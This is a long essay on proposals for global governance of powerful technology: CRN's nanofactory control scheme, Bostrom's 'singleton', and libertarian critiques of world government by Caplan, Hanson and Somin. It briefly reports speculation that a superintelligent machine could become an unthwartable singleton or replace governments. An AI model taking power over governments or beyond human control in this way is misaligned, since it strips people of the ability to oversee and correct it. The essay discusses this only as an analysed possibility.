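Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002. WorldChanging's *Revolution in a Box* (2006) described it as the work of a couple of volunteers. The founders wanted people to have nanofactories at home, with an international body deciding what the factories could make. In an October 2003 press release, *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology*, Treder estimated that such a body might take twenty years to set up. He thought the work should begin immediately because the technology could arrive sooner.

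In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix argued that the safest course might be a single international project to develop the technology. The project would have to start before national programmes became established, because countries that already had one would be reluctant to join. It would then distribute restricted factories widely, partly for humanitarian reasons and partly so that others would have little reason to develop unrestricted ones.

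Phoenix and Treder separated the control of factories from the control of products. A car from a nanofactory would be no more able to turn into grey goo than an ordinary car. The one product that the administrators could never allow was a factory without restrictions, because its owner could make anything, including more unrestricted factories. They proposed to prevent this as follows:

- Before making anything, a factory would ask a central controller for permission. It would build only designs from a central library and would refuse any that lacked the library's digital signature.
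- Each design could carry its own conditions. A factory might make medical tools only for a doctor, or an untested prototype only for its inventor.
- The factory would need a constant connection to the network. If it lost the connection it would permanently disable itself, and if someone tried to open it, it would report the attempt so that the police could make an arrest.
- The administrators would know where each factory was. They could apply local laws to it, and they could switch off every factory of a particular model if somebody found a security flaw.

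Inventors would work with ready-made blocks a thousand atoms wide, each containing about a billion atoms. Each block would be smaller than a bacterium but big enough for a motor or a computer. Inventors could combine the blocks freely but couldn't rearrange the atoms inside them, so they couldn't use them to design a new fabricator. Phoenix and Treder thought even children could safely invent things this way. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit had suggested something similar in "Safety, Accidents and Abuse", a chapter of their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*. In their version, regulators would inspect experimental devices, and special-purpose machines would make the approved products.

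Hal Finney had recommended digital signatures as a way for people to escape official monitoring. In this scheme, a central authority would use them to control what every household could manufacture, and would have a record of what each household had asked for.

The system's technical weakness is that a single failure could defeat it. If somebody removed the restrictions from one factory, and it and its copies each made another every hour, there would be about a million of them after twenty hours. Phoenix and Treder believed that the controls could be made "virtually unbreakable", which was optimistic even in 2003, when people routinely defeated the copy protection on music and films. Treder acknowledged the risk from users in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, writing that "the factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." He and Phoenix argued more convincingly that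 fewer people would try to break a system that already gave them almost everything they wanted at low cost. That should be true of most hobbyists and consumers, but it wouldn't be true of Sandberg's "crazies", who would want precisely the things on the forbidden list.

Someone would therefore have to police the technology. Phoenix wrote that a nanotechnology police force would need wide powers to use force on people and property, sometimes at random, and that it was "crucial that such an organization be incorruptible". He borrowed from the writer Jane Jacobs the idea that guarding and trading require different moral codes, and added a third code for people who create information and give it away. A good police officer is loyal and obeys orders, a good merchant competes honestly, and a good open-source programmer publishes everything. He concluded that no single organisation could administer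 nanotechnology, because none could follow all three codes.

This is hard to reconcile with the group's later call for a single international administration. The two are compatible if the administration is a framework within which separate bodies do the policing, trading and inventing, but then something has to stop the police from taking over the rest. Phoenix thought organisations that overreach eventually fail, and gave the Soviet Union as an example. But he also thought nanotechnology would develop too quickly for the world to wait for that. *Administering Nanotechnology*, a post on the Foresight Institute's site, tried to design such an administration, which had to represent governments, companies and individuals and act both quickly and prudently. The post appeared under the heading "from the bell-the-cat dept.", after the fable in which the mice agree that the cat should wear a bell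 but none will put it on.

Phoenix and Treder also worried that their plan might only partly work. In the article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix warned that protectionism or exaggerated security fears might keep cheap water filters and computers from the poor, or that suppliers might overcharge them. He cited the United States' recent obstruction of a trade agreement on affordable medicines. He argued that people who were shut out would steal or copy the technology, and that small factories would be easy to hide. Once weapons or unrestricted factories had spread, preventing guerrilla attacks would require "inspection of literally every cubic millimeter, or continuous surveillance of entire populations". Treder repeated the fear of constant surveillance in *A Time to Prepare*. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix listed "worldwide oppressive governance"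 among the dangers of molecular manufacturing, but also said that some international regulation might be necessary.

### What became of the forecast

In 2003 Phoenix had very little doubt that molecular manufacturing would arrive within thirty years, and thought it might take only ten. Some prominent scientists thought it would never arrive. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that a robot arm made of atoms would be too thick to handle individual atoms and that the atoms would stick to it. Drexler replied that assemblers would guide reactive molecules into place without needing to pick up atoms one by one. Government money meanwhile went mostly to new materials, electronics and chemistry.

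The ten years passed without a nanofactory, but the thirty-year forecast runs until 2033. In *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance* (2008), Treder recalled that people had mostly dismissed the group's early proposals as "unachievable, ill-advised, or both". He still believed that the technology was coming, but accepted that an international administration might not be necessary. Phoenix told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014) that a government project could succeed in as few as ten years from its start, a forecast that gives no date unless a government starts one. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found only a few small non-profits focused on the subject and little explicit academic attention to it.

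On Treder's timetable, an administration begun in 2003 would have been ready in about 2023, with authority over a kind of factory that did not exist. A missed date doesn't refute an argument about what would happen if somebody built such a factory, but it does affect how much people should spend on preparing for one. Supporters could call the administration insurance, while critics could reasonably ask what work an international body with inspectors and police powers would have had before the factories existed.

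Robin Hanson returned to the episode in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about Bostrom's later work. He worried that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggested studying the policy world's poor response to extreme nanotechnology scenarios as an example. He thought the best lesson might be to improve governance in general, since it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an equally unlikely one that calls for less.

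## The singleton: Bostrom's 2005 concept and its claim to neutrality

Phoenix and Treder had proposed a single institution for one technology. In 2005 Bostrom wrote *What is a Singleton?*, a seven-page note, to name a much larger class of world orders. A philosophy journal published it the next year. In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. Bostrom used the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

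A world government could fit this description, but so could much else. Bostrom's examples are:

- a democratic world republic
- a world dictatorship
- a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans
- a civilisation whose members have all come to hold fundamentally the same values, and so act together as one agency
- a moral code that has spread to everyone and enforces itself

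The moral code is the least familiar of these. Bostrom imagined one whose followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders. He gave no numbers, but suppose a follower loses 2 points in every dealing by keeping to the code and gains 5 when the other person also follows it. If 20% of people follow the code, a newcomer gains 1 point on average and loses 2, so joining leaves them worse off. Above 40%, joining leaves them better off, and each new follower increases the benefit for the rest. The code could then spread to everybody without a ruler, if people can tell who follows it. If it also directed behaviour closely enough to produce coordinated action across the world, Bostrom would call it a singleton.

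Bostrom was using the word "singleton" years before 2005. In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a post to the Extropians list on 8 September 1998, he defined it as "a power which does not face any external competition". His "singleton thesis" at the time was that a permanent one would form in the "non-distant future". The idea of a civilisation united by its values appeared earlier, in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997), which suggested that all sufficiently advanced cultures might converge, perhaps because their superintelligent machines would all discover the same reasons for acting and either persuade the governments or replace them.

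In late November 1998, Bostrom was still looking for a good definition of a singleton. He wrote in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* that the concept had "more to do with global efficiency" than with a single mind, and that a singleton could have many different goals, such as letting people pursue their own goals without coercion. Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, answered that this should be called "noncoercive world government", and that the two halves of the phrase sounded odd together for a reason. Bostrom replied on 29 November by imagining people living as software in a world where the singleton had made it physically impossible to hurt or rob anyone, or to forcibly stop others from forming their own communities.

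Someone would still have decided what counts as harm and who owns what, and built those decisions into the world so that no one could disobey, even if nobody needed to fear the police. McCluskey's doubt therefore seems justified to me if it is about who decides, even if Bostrom had answered it as a doubt about force.

### Three test cases

The United Nations is not a singleton, since it has neither of the powers in Bostrom's definition. Bostrom counted it and the League of Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government. But any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself, and the UN depends on its members for money and soldiers. It can't tax anyone or change a great power's borders.

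Two superpowers with a firm treaty are harder to classify. If either can leave, the world has two independent decision-makers at the top and is multipolar, even if it is peaceful. If the treaty creates a joint body that neither can defy, it probably qualifies, since *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) includes "a stable alliance of leading powers" among the possible forms. The answer is less clear if both sides keep the treaty for a century only because breaking it would ruin them, since they remain independent but can't safely act on that independence. A treaty might also be unbreakable but cover only one kind of weapon. The parties would then have solved an important problem together, but each would still set its own taxes, so the arrangement would lack the second power in Bostrom's definition. Cases like these depend on how much control is "effective" and which features are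 "major", which Bostrom didn't specify. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, by Pablo, uses a looser test, under which humanity is a singleton if it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent".

Bostrom held that a world government is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies or an alien civilisation within reach of Earth. Several singletons can exist in the universe if they are too far apart to affect one another. A government that ruled the whole Earth could therefore stop being a singleton when a settlement on Mars became able to defend its independence, even if nothing had changed on Earth.

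A singleton that wanted to remain one would have a strong reason to control who leaves. In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Bostrom suggested that it could postpone large-scale colonisation until it knew how to ensure that all colonisers and their descendants had a basic desire to obey its laws. He treated this as a technical problem, but an Extropian would have seen it as a political one, because emigration has long been a way to escape a government.

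### What a singleton is supposed to prevent

Bostrom wanted a singleton "of a good type" mainly because it could solve problems that might be unsolvable with many independent powers at the top. He listed four. The first two were the kind of arms race that Gubrud had feared and a race to colonise space that would waste the resources there. A singleton could also prevent extreme inequality, in which a state, a small group or one person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or dispossess everyone else. Finally, it could stop evolution from gradually eliminating whatever makes life worth living.

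Inequality doesn't fit the list well. Bostrom noted that the group with the lead might itself become a singleton, and argued that people who set up a singleton beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. This supports creating a good singleton before a bad one arrives, but gives no reason to prefer singletons in general.

Much of Bostrom's early writing on the subject is about the two remaining problems, the space race and evolution. In both, competitors who care only about competing gradually displace those who also care about other things.

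### Hanson's race to the stars

The argument about space comes from Robin Hanson. He suggested in *The Great Filter* that colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long would "become outnumbered by others", then turned this into an economic model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998).

Ships, which he called seeds, land at a star and build a colony. The colony grows for a while and then launches more ships towards stars farther out. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so the first ship to arrive gets it. Let R be the resources a colony has when it launches and C the cost of a ship, so that it can send R/C ships. Let A be the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. The average number of new colonies each colony founds is then

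G = R / (C × A).

If a generation covers a distance x in a time T, the frontier moves at a speed of x/T. Hanson argued that the colonists at the very front will be those with the highest speed that still keeps G at 1 or more. If G were 2, some colonists could launch earlier, with fewer resources, or aim for more distant stars. They would lose more ships but still replace themselves, and they would overtake everyone else. Others could then overtake them in the same way, until G fell to 1. On average, therefore, only one of the ships launched by each frontier colony survives to found another colony.

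Hanson's colonists can begin with any mixture of values, so he didn't have to assume that they want this way of life. Suppose one group spends 100 years at each star before moving on, and another spends 300 years so that it can build concert halls. If both make journeys of ten light years that take a century, the first group advances ten light years every 200 years and the second takes 400. The slower group will find every good star ahead of it already taken. After enough generations, the only colonists at the frontier will be those whose values lead them to move on quickly enough to stay there.

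The pressure would also lead frontier colonists to put enormous resources into building tougher ships. Suppose only one ship in a trillion survives a journey, so that a colony needs a trillion ships to found one new colony. If the danger is the same in every light year, an ordinary ship has one chance in a million of surviving each half of the journey, and a ship that can penetrate twice as far has the same chance of surviving the whole. A million of these tougher ships would therefore be as effective as a trillion ordinary ones. Doubling the toughness again would reduce the number needed to a thousand.

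Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Bostrom cited the paper as a model that predicts the burning of the cosmic commons "in the absence of a singleton", which goes further than Hanson did. Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, and he left property rights and other kinds of coordination among colonies for later research. He had worked out what happens without coordination, but hadn't shown that only a singleton could provide it. His fire also leaves a great deal unburned. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources, such as a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars in which nearby matter blocked less than 1% of each star's light. (He did allow that slower waves of colonists might come later for the leftovers.)

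When Hanson announced the paper on the Extropians list in March 1998, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders of regions that coordinated internally, so that the interiors could stay fairly undisturbed. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to see. *Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, raises a different difficulty. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to work. A civilisation that sent probes directly to very distant places would have few generations, and competition might lead to different behaviour. Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period, which is a more careful claim than Bostrom's.

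### Evolution after humans

*The Future of Human Evolution*, a draft of which circulated in 2001, makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on spaceships. Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution, having produced us, will keep producing better things. He imagined people becoming "uploads", minds scanned from brains and run on computers. Uploads can copy themselves almost instantly and hire specialised mental modules to do their arithmetic, their talking and eventually their decision-making. An upload that insists on doing everything itself loses business to those that outsource. This process might end in a rich and intricate economy with nobody conscious in it. In a less extreme version, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because play, friendship and art no longer help them compete.

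Bostrom called the beings who still enjoy such things "eudaemonic agents". He gave three reasons to doubt that their pleasures would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads may not need mates. An auditor could certify a person's qualities more efficiently than a display could. And many displays, such as macho violence, have no value in themselves.

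Bostrom saw two possible remedies if competition led to this outcome. The first was to prevent ruthless competitors from ever arising. He thought this would fail because learning and self-improvement have unpredictable effects, and because some people alive now would happily give up leisure to multiply. The second was to change the rules so that eudaemonic agents do well, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their human range. He doubted that a free market would do this on its own. Powerful competitors might steal from the rest, values might drift over time, and everyone could leave others to bear the burden of preserving the good life.

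Suppose two powers each begin with half of the world's economy. If one taxes joyless labour and grows at 2% a year, while the other doesn't and grows at 3%, the humane power will have 27% of the total after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. Bostrom concluded that "reining in evolution is a feat that could only be accomplished by a singleton", since a power with no competitors can be less productive than it might be without losing its position.

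In this example, though, the humane power's economy grows nearly 20,000-fold over five centuries, so it loses only in relative terms. Bostrom recognised the difference between dying out and having a shrinking share. He doubted that the smaller party could keep its property forever, and he regarded the outcome as a disaster even if it could, because most of the universe's resources would go to worthless ends. The first point is about defence, which need not come from a singleton. The second matters a great deal to someone who wants to fill the universe with good lives, but less to someone who mainly wants to be left alone.

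Bostrom also described how eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning it. In a general war for resources, coalitions would bargain for allies, and advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to one side. Some eudaemonic agents could join the winning coalition on terms that protected them permanently. He called this a costly and risky detour, and noted that the victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton anyway.

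Bostrom didn't claim that the bleak scenarios were likely, and he added that creating a singleton might increase other risks, including permanent global tyranny.

### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi returned to the problem and found more than one solution. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The paper's main historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory, and farming spread across most of the world without anyone deciding that it should.

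In Assadi's model, any of three conditions could stop this from happening again:

- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same thing by agreement among independent actors.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors, because nobody could conquer it.

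To explain coordination without a ruler, Assadi draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. States did something similar when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Future governments might put money in escrow as a guarantee of good behaviour, or jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, though each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the design.

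The Andaman Islanders are an example of defence. They kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi also mentions that groups with unusual values might compete as hard as anyone until they were safe, then start living by their values. If so, selection for ruthless behaviour doesn't always select for ruthless people, and Hanson's music lovers could put off building concert halls until they were safe.

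Multiplying the probabilities of the three conditions gives a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future. These are the chance of no world government, the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage given neither. For example, someone who puts these at 70%, 60% and 75% should think an evolutionary future is at least about 32% likely. The probability could be higher because a world government might exist and still fail to use its power well. Assadi doesn't recommend particular figures, and the calculation assumes that nothing else would prevent such a future and that humanity doesn't go extinct first. Still, dismissing the danger takes a lot of confidence in at least one of world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage.

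Assadi is wary of world government, the obvious remedy, because moving towards it also makes global tyranny more likely, and suggests that multilateral coordination may be better to promote.

### Would one ever form?

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thought it more likely true than not. His evidence was mainly historical. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and the next step in that series would be a single order for everyone. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control could help to create a singleton. So could a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or in Drexler's nanotechnology, or a catastrophe after which people felt they needed one, as the world wars had led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Cryptography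 might make a singleton harder to create, much as Finney had hoped. Good enough security technology might make a singleton last forever.

The historical trend toward larger political units is real but inconclusive. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time Earth can support life. Large political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires dissolved.

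The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it would be true if a republic, a dictatorship, a machine, a shared set of values or a moral code achieved supremacy at any time in the future. In 1998 Bostrom had predicted that a singleton would form fairly soon and be permanent, but by 2005 he had dropped both the timing and the permanence. A person could accept the later version and still think a world government very unlikely.

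### Is the concept neutral?

Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". His definition doesn't imply approval, since it covers both a world dictatorship and a world republic. *Singleton*, a LessWrong entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, adds that a singleton might destroy civilisation as soon as it came to power.

Bostrom also described the disadvantages of a singleton. When one state adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. None of this can happen when a singleton goes bad, because nobody is outside it. Some singletons would be bureaucratic and wasteful, and an attempt to create one by force could start a terrible war. He thought trying to prevent one could sometimes be dangerous too. A good singleton might reduce the risk of stagnation by deliberately keeping a variety of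 societies within it.

So the definition passes the test, but I think the case Bostrom built on it is less even-handed, starting with what he took these world orders to have in common. He wrote that all singletons share "one essential property: the ability to solve global coordination problems". But all singletons also leave nowhere outside their authority, which follows more directly from the definition, since it is about supremacy. Someone who called them "orders without exit" would be describing the same world orders, but would probably start by asking how people could get rid of a bad one.

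The power to coordinate is also less reliable than the power to suppress rivals. The Soviet government controlled both the rivers that fed the Aral Sea and the cotton farms that used the water. It had no competitor to bargain with over the water, yet its planners dried up most of the sea. A singleton could stop an arms race between its subjects, since it must be able to defeat any threat to itself. It would prevent extreme inequality or a joyless economy only if whoever controlled it wanted to, and a dictator might want the opposite.

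The breadth of the concept causes another difficulty. If a singleton is any arrangement that can hold off competition worldwide, including a treaty among equals or a shared moral code, then it is almost true by definition that only a singleton can control evolution, and the claim gives no particular support to world government. If a singleton must be a central authority, the claim is no longer true by definition, but Assadi's fishers and islanders suggest that it may be false. Assadi admits that the line between government and coordination is blurred, and isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s. This blurred line makes it easy to defend the claim in its broad sense and then apply it in the narrow one.

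But the same breadth can favour decentralisation. A reader persuaded by the argument about arms races could look for the loosest arrangement that would prevent them, and a self-enforcing code is close to the Extropians' spontaneous order. Bostrom said that a singleton could be minimal and barely noticeable in daily life, but it would still need the power to defeat anyone who tried to replace it, even with something better.

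The comparison tilts the argument most, because Bostrom credits the advantages to a singleton "of a good type" and puts most of the dangers under the heading of a bad one. His abstract in the journal gives a reason for favouring a good singleton and omits the disadvantages. But nobody who creates a singleton can guarantee that it will be a good one. Suppose a good singleton is worth 100, a bad one 0, and a world of competing powers 40. Creating a singleton is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting a good one is above 40%, and the note contains no estimate of that chance.

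## Libertarian economists against a single world authority

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He gave the estimate in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

### Why totalitarian states ended

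Caplan used "totalitarian" to mean a government that tries to remake human nature and uses terror to do it, while one party controls the economy, the army and the press. He counted more than 100 million civilian deaths under such governments in the twentieth century. He asked whether it was luck that the main totalitarian governments did not last long, since ordinary dictatorships, which have more modest aims, often do.

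Caplan thought it largely was. The Nazis fell only because they lost a war, and Hitler's generals had favoured a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while they were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good, so Caplan rejected the common view that communism ended because it didn't work. He thought reform came because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he couldn't contain.

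Succession was therefore the weak point, and Caplan thought this was mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials were the most likely to see these countries for themselves, and they could tell that life there was better. A regime could protect its future leaders from doubt by cutting off contact, as Albania and North Korea did. But then it could no longer borrow ideas, and it would fall behind until a foreign power could remove it at little risk. Caplan called this the "totalitarian dilemma" when he previewed the chapter on the economics site Econlib (2005).

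A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma, because its officials would have no freer country to visit and it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. Stagnation might even help, since forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. Caplan thought a few totalitarian states sharing the world, as in Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the historical ones were, because each would only have to keep up with others that were stagnating too.

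Technology could also solve the succession problem. Caplan didn't think surveillance would make much difference, because the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He also thought a camera in every home would do little to expose an official who kept his doubts to himself. He worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out of the party, drugs that made people docile, and medicine that kept a dictator alive indefinitely.

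This argument rests on very few cases. Caplan admitted that the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they count as roughly one observation. North Korea is also a difficult case for him, because its ruling family has twice passed power from father to son despite bordering a rich democracy, and its nuclear weapons make the regime dangerous to remove however far behind it falls. If such a state can last, freer neighbours are a weaker check than Caplan supposed and losing them would matter less, though they still matter a great deal to the more than 99% of humanity who live outside North Korea.

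### What the 5% contains

Caplan called his estimate a guess, but he thought explicit probabilities make it easier to see where people disagree. He also said how the estimate would change in four situations.

| Situation | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall for 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
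| No further information | 5% |
| Genetic screening becomes cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of 250, so nearly all of the danger depends on countries merging. They also imply that Caplan thought a complete merger was at most 20% likely, because 25% of any higher probability would exceed his total of 5%. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he wrote that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50%, his total should be above 12.5%. Perhaps he was imagining a looser union in which countries would formally survive, but he didn't say so.

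*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the effective altruism careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a reason to keep the estimate low. A regime would have to gain control of much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, resistance at home and social change.

Caplan's practical warning was for people who wrote books like the one he was contributing to. He feared that exaggerated predictions of doom would become the excuse for a world government, and that totalitarianism would follow. Such a government might also be bad at the job. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and in a totalitarian state people are afraid to report bad news. (Caplan allowed that these regimes can be very effective once they take a threat seriously, as the speed of the Soviet atomic bomb project showed.)

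Caplan conceded that if humanity is doomed without drastic action, a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. The argument then depends on the size of the other risks, which he thought were small. On Econlib in August 2008, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that he had never lost sleep over totalitarianism, the subject of his own chapter. Bostrom had put the chance of existential disaster at 25% or more. Even on that figure, a world government with a 25% chance of turning totalitarian would not be worth creating if the two outcomes were equally bad. But they may not be equally bad, because a tyranny that ended after a thousand years would leave humanity able to recover, and so wouldn't be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

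### Hanson on collective suicide

Robin Hanson, Caplan's colleague at George Mason, argued that a world government might destroy civilisation. *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, begins with someone whose mood changes every month and who will die in any month when it turns suicidal. To live for 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. Hanson thought the mind's divisions help, because a suicidal part rarely wins a majority.

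Hanson uses "suicide" for any spell of broken thinking that leads to ruin, such as when a leader misjudges a crisis and refuses to listen to reason. In a decentralised world, when one power ruins itself, others tend to take over its place and resources, but a world government would have no one to replace it. People would still be tempted to create one because it would solve immediate problems, and the decision would look wise for a long time. Hanson's tentative best guess was that this is the largest obstacle humanity still faces, and that alien civilisations have faced it too.

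He gave no yearly risk, but suppose that any power has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself in a given year.

| World | Chance that civilisation ends in a given year | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One power | 0.001 | 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 |
| Five independent powers, each able to destroy only itself and replaceable within the year | 0.001⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵ | almost exactly 1 |
| Five independent powers, each able to destroy everyone | about 0.005 | 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 |

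The argument assumes that each power's disasters stay local. If they do, having five powers is much safer than having one, but if they don't, it is much more dangerous. Let f be the share of these disasters that kill everyone. The yearly risk of everyone dying is then about 0.005 × f with five powers, compared with 0.001 with one, so five are safer only if f is below one in five. With 200 such powers, f would have to be below one in 200.

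Hanson recognised this. He wrote that nuclear states face more risk when more people can launch the weapons, and that a large enough power would destroy civilisation if it destroyed itself. One of his readers replied that the United States and Russia might already be that large, and that a world government could reduce the number of actors with such weapons. In their chapter on nanotechnology in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder had similarly argued that, unless adequate defences were possible, as few actors as possible should be trying to get weapons that could kill all unprotected people.

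Hanson's argument is strong where a central authority might adopt ruinous policies, or where settlements orbit stars too far apart to harm one another. But it is weak when applied to the arms races that Bostrom wanted a singleton to stop, because the weapons may kill everyone, no matter who uses them.

The other assumptions matter too, though less. If one disaster in ten came from an idea or a panic that affected all five powers at once, the yearly risk in the second row would rise to about 0.0001, and the chance of surviving a thousand years would fall to about 0.90. A world government could reach the same figure by cutting its own yearly risk to a tenth. Another reader thought good design could do this, because political moods tend to change gradually and staggered elections prevent a brief mood from determining who controls the government. Hanson's remark about divided minds supports this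 reply, since a government can have divisions too.

### A world government that works

Hanson later worried that a world government might govern well. He had invented futarchy, a system in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Traders bet on how well the goal will be met with and without each proposal, and the government adopts the proposal if the forecast is better with it. In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson expected that organisations governed this way could grow larger, perhaps even into a world government. He hoped such a government might prevent civilisation from collapsing if it had a shared long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation couldn't meet.

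About a year later, around the end of 2025, he wrote in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad goals. He had long feared that a world government might decay, destroy itself or forbid the settlement of space, but these dangers weren't urgent because existing forms of government seemed too incompetent to manage a whole world for long. Futarchy could change that. If people gave a world government run by futarchy the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while keeping residents happy, it might be very good at preventing rivals, while its culture gradually drifted towards habits that reduced the population to nothing.

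This objection differs from Caplan's because it doesn't require anyone to be cruel or even unhappy. It also means that better institutions wouldn't necessarily make a world government safer. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson said he wasn't an "axiomatic libertarian" with a moral objection to government. He had favoured less government because he thought coordination problems were milder, and governments worse at solving them, than other people did. If his own invention succeeded, the second reason would disappear. He suggested weak government may have been useful in the past because it left room for competition, which weeded out cultures that didn't work.

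The danger depends on futarchy working at a scale where nobody has tried it. Hanson wrote that it was only then getting substantial trials, 25 years after he invented it. He expected organisations with simple measures of success, such as companies with a share price, to be among the first users. A world government would need a measure of success that billions of people could agree on and that officials couldn't manipulate.

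### Nowhere to move to

Ilya Somin, a law professor at the same university, opposed world government because he wanted people to be able to leave their governments. He first made the case in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) and later reworked it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Somin dislikes nationalism and favours nearly open borders, so the usual charge of xenophobia against critics of world government doesn't apply to him.

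He calls moving to a better-run place "foot voting" and thinks it is better in important ways than voting at the ballot box. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study the issues. Someone choosing where to live gets what they choose, so they have a strong reason to learn about it. Governments that want to keep workers and investment also have to treat them reasonably well. Under a world government, people could still vote, but they would have to judge policies for places they knew almost nothing about, and if the government became oppressive they would have nowhere to go.

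Somin admitted that a world government might increase foot voting by abolishing border controls between its regions. This is a bigger concession than he suggested, since many people today can't get permission to live in the countries they would choose. He answered that many governments restrict movement even within their own territory. Still, a refugee today needs only one country to open its border, while a world government could close every route to people fleeing it.

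He also saw no guarantee that a democratic world government would stay democratic. If it had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, he wrote, the risk over a century would be 37%. The risk is actually 63%, which makes his example stronger than he realised; 37% is the chance of avoiding dictatorship (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). He thought 1% might be too low for a world in which most people have little or no experience of democracy. A world dictator would also have a monopoly on nuclear weapons and could use them on a rebellious city without fear of retaliation.

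Somin preferred to address global problems through agreements among a few major powers. When only five or so have to act, each knows that the effort will fail if it drops out, so none can leave the work to the others. His examples include trade agreements and the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a few violations of such agreements do limited harm, unlike a single use of the weapons Bostrom feared. Somin didn't rule out that world government might be the only answer to some grave danger, but he wanted such claims treated with much more scepticism.

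### Hughes and Bostrom reply

James Hughes, the sociologist who had surveyed transhumanist politics, defended world government in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), a talk to researchers on catastrophic risk. He said he had favoured it since writing a college application essay about it in 1978. He complained of a "strong libertarian bias" in his audience, citing Anders Sandberg's remark that morning that the risks of government were severe. Hughes agreed that they were, but said that people notice the harm governments do more readily than the harm that follows when nobody governs.

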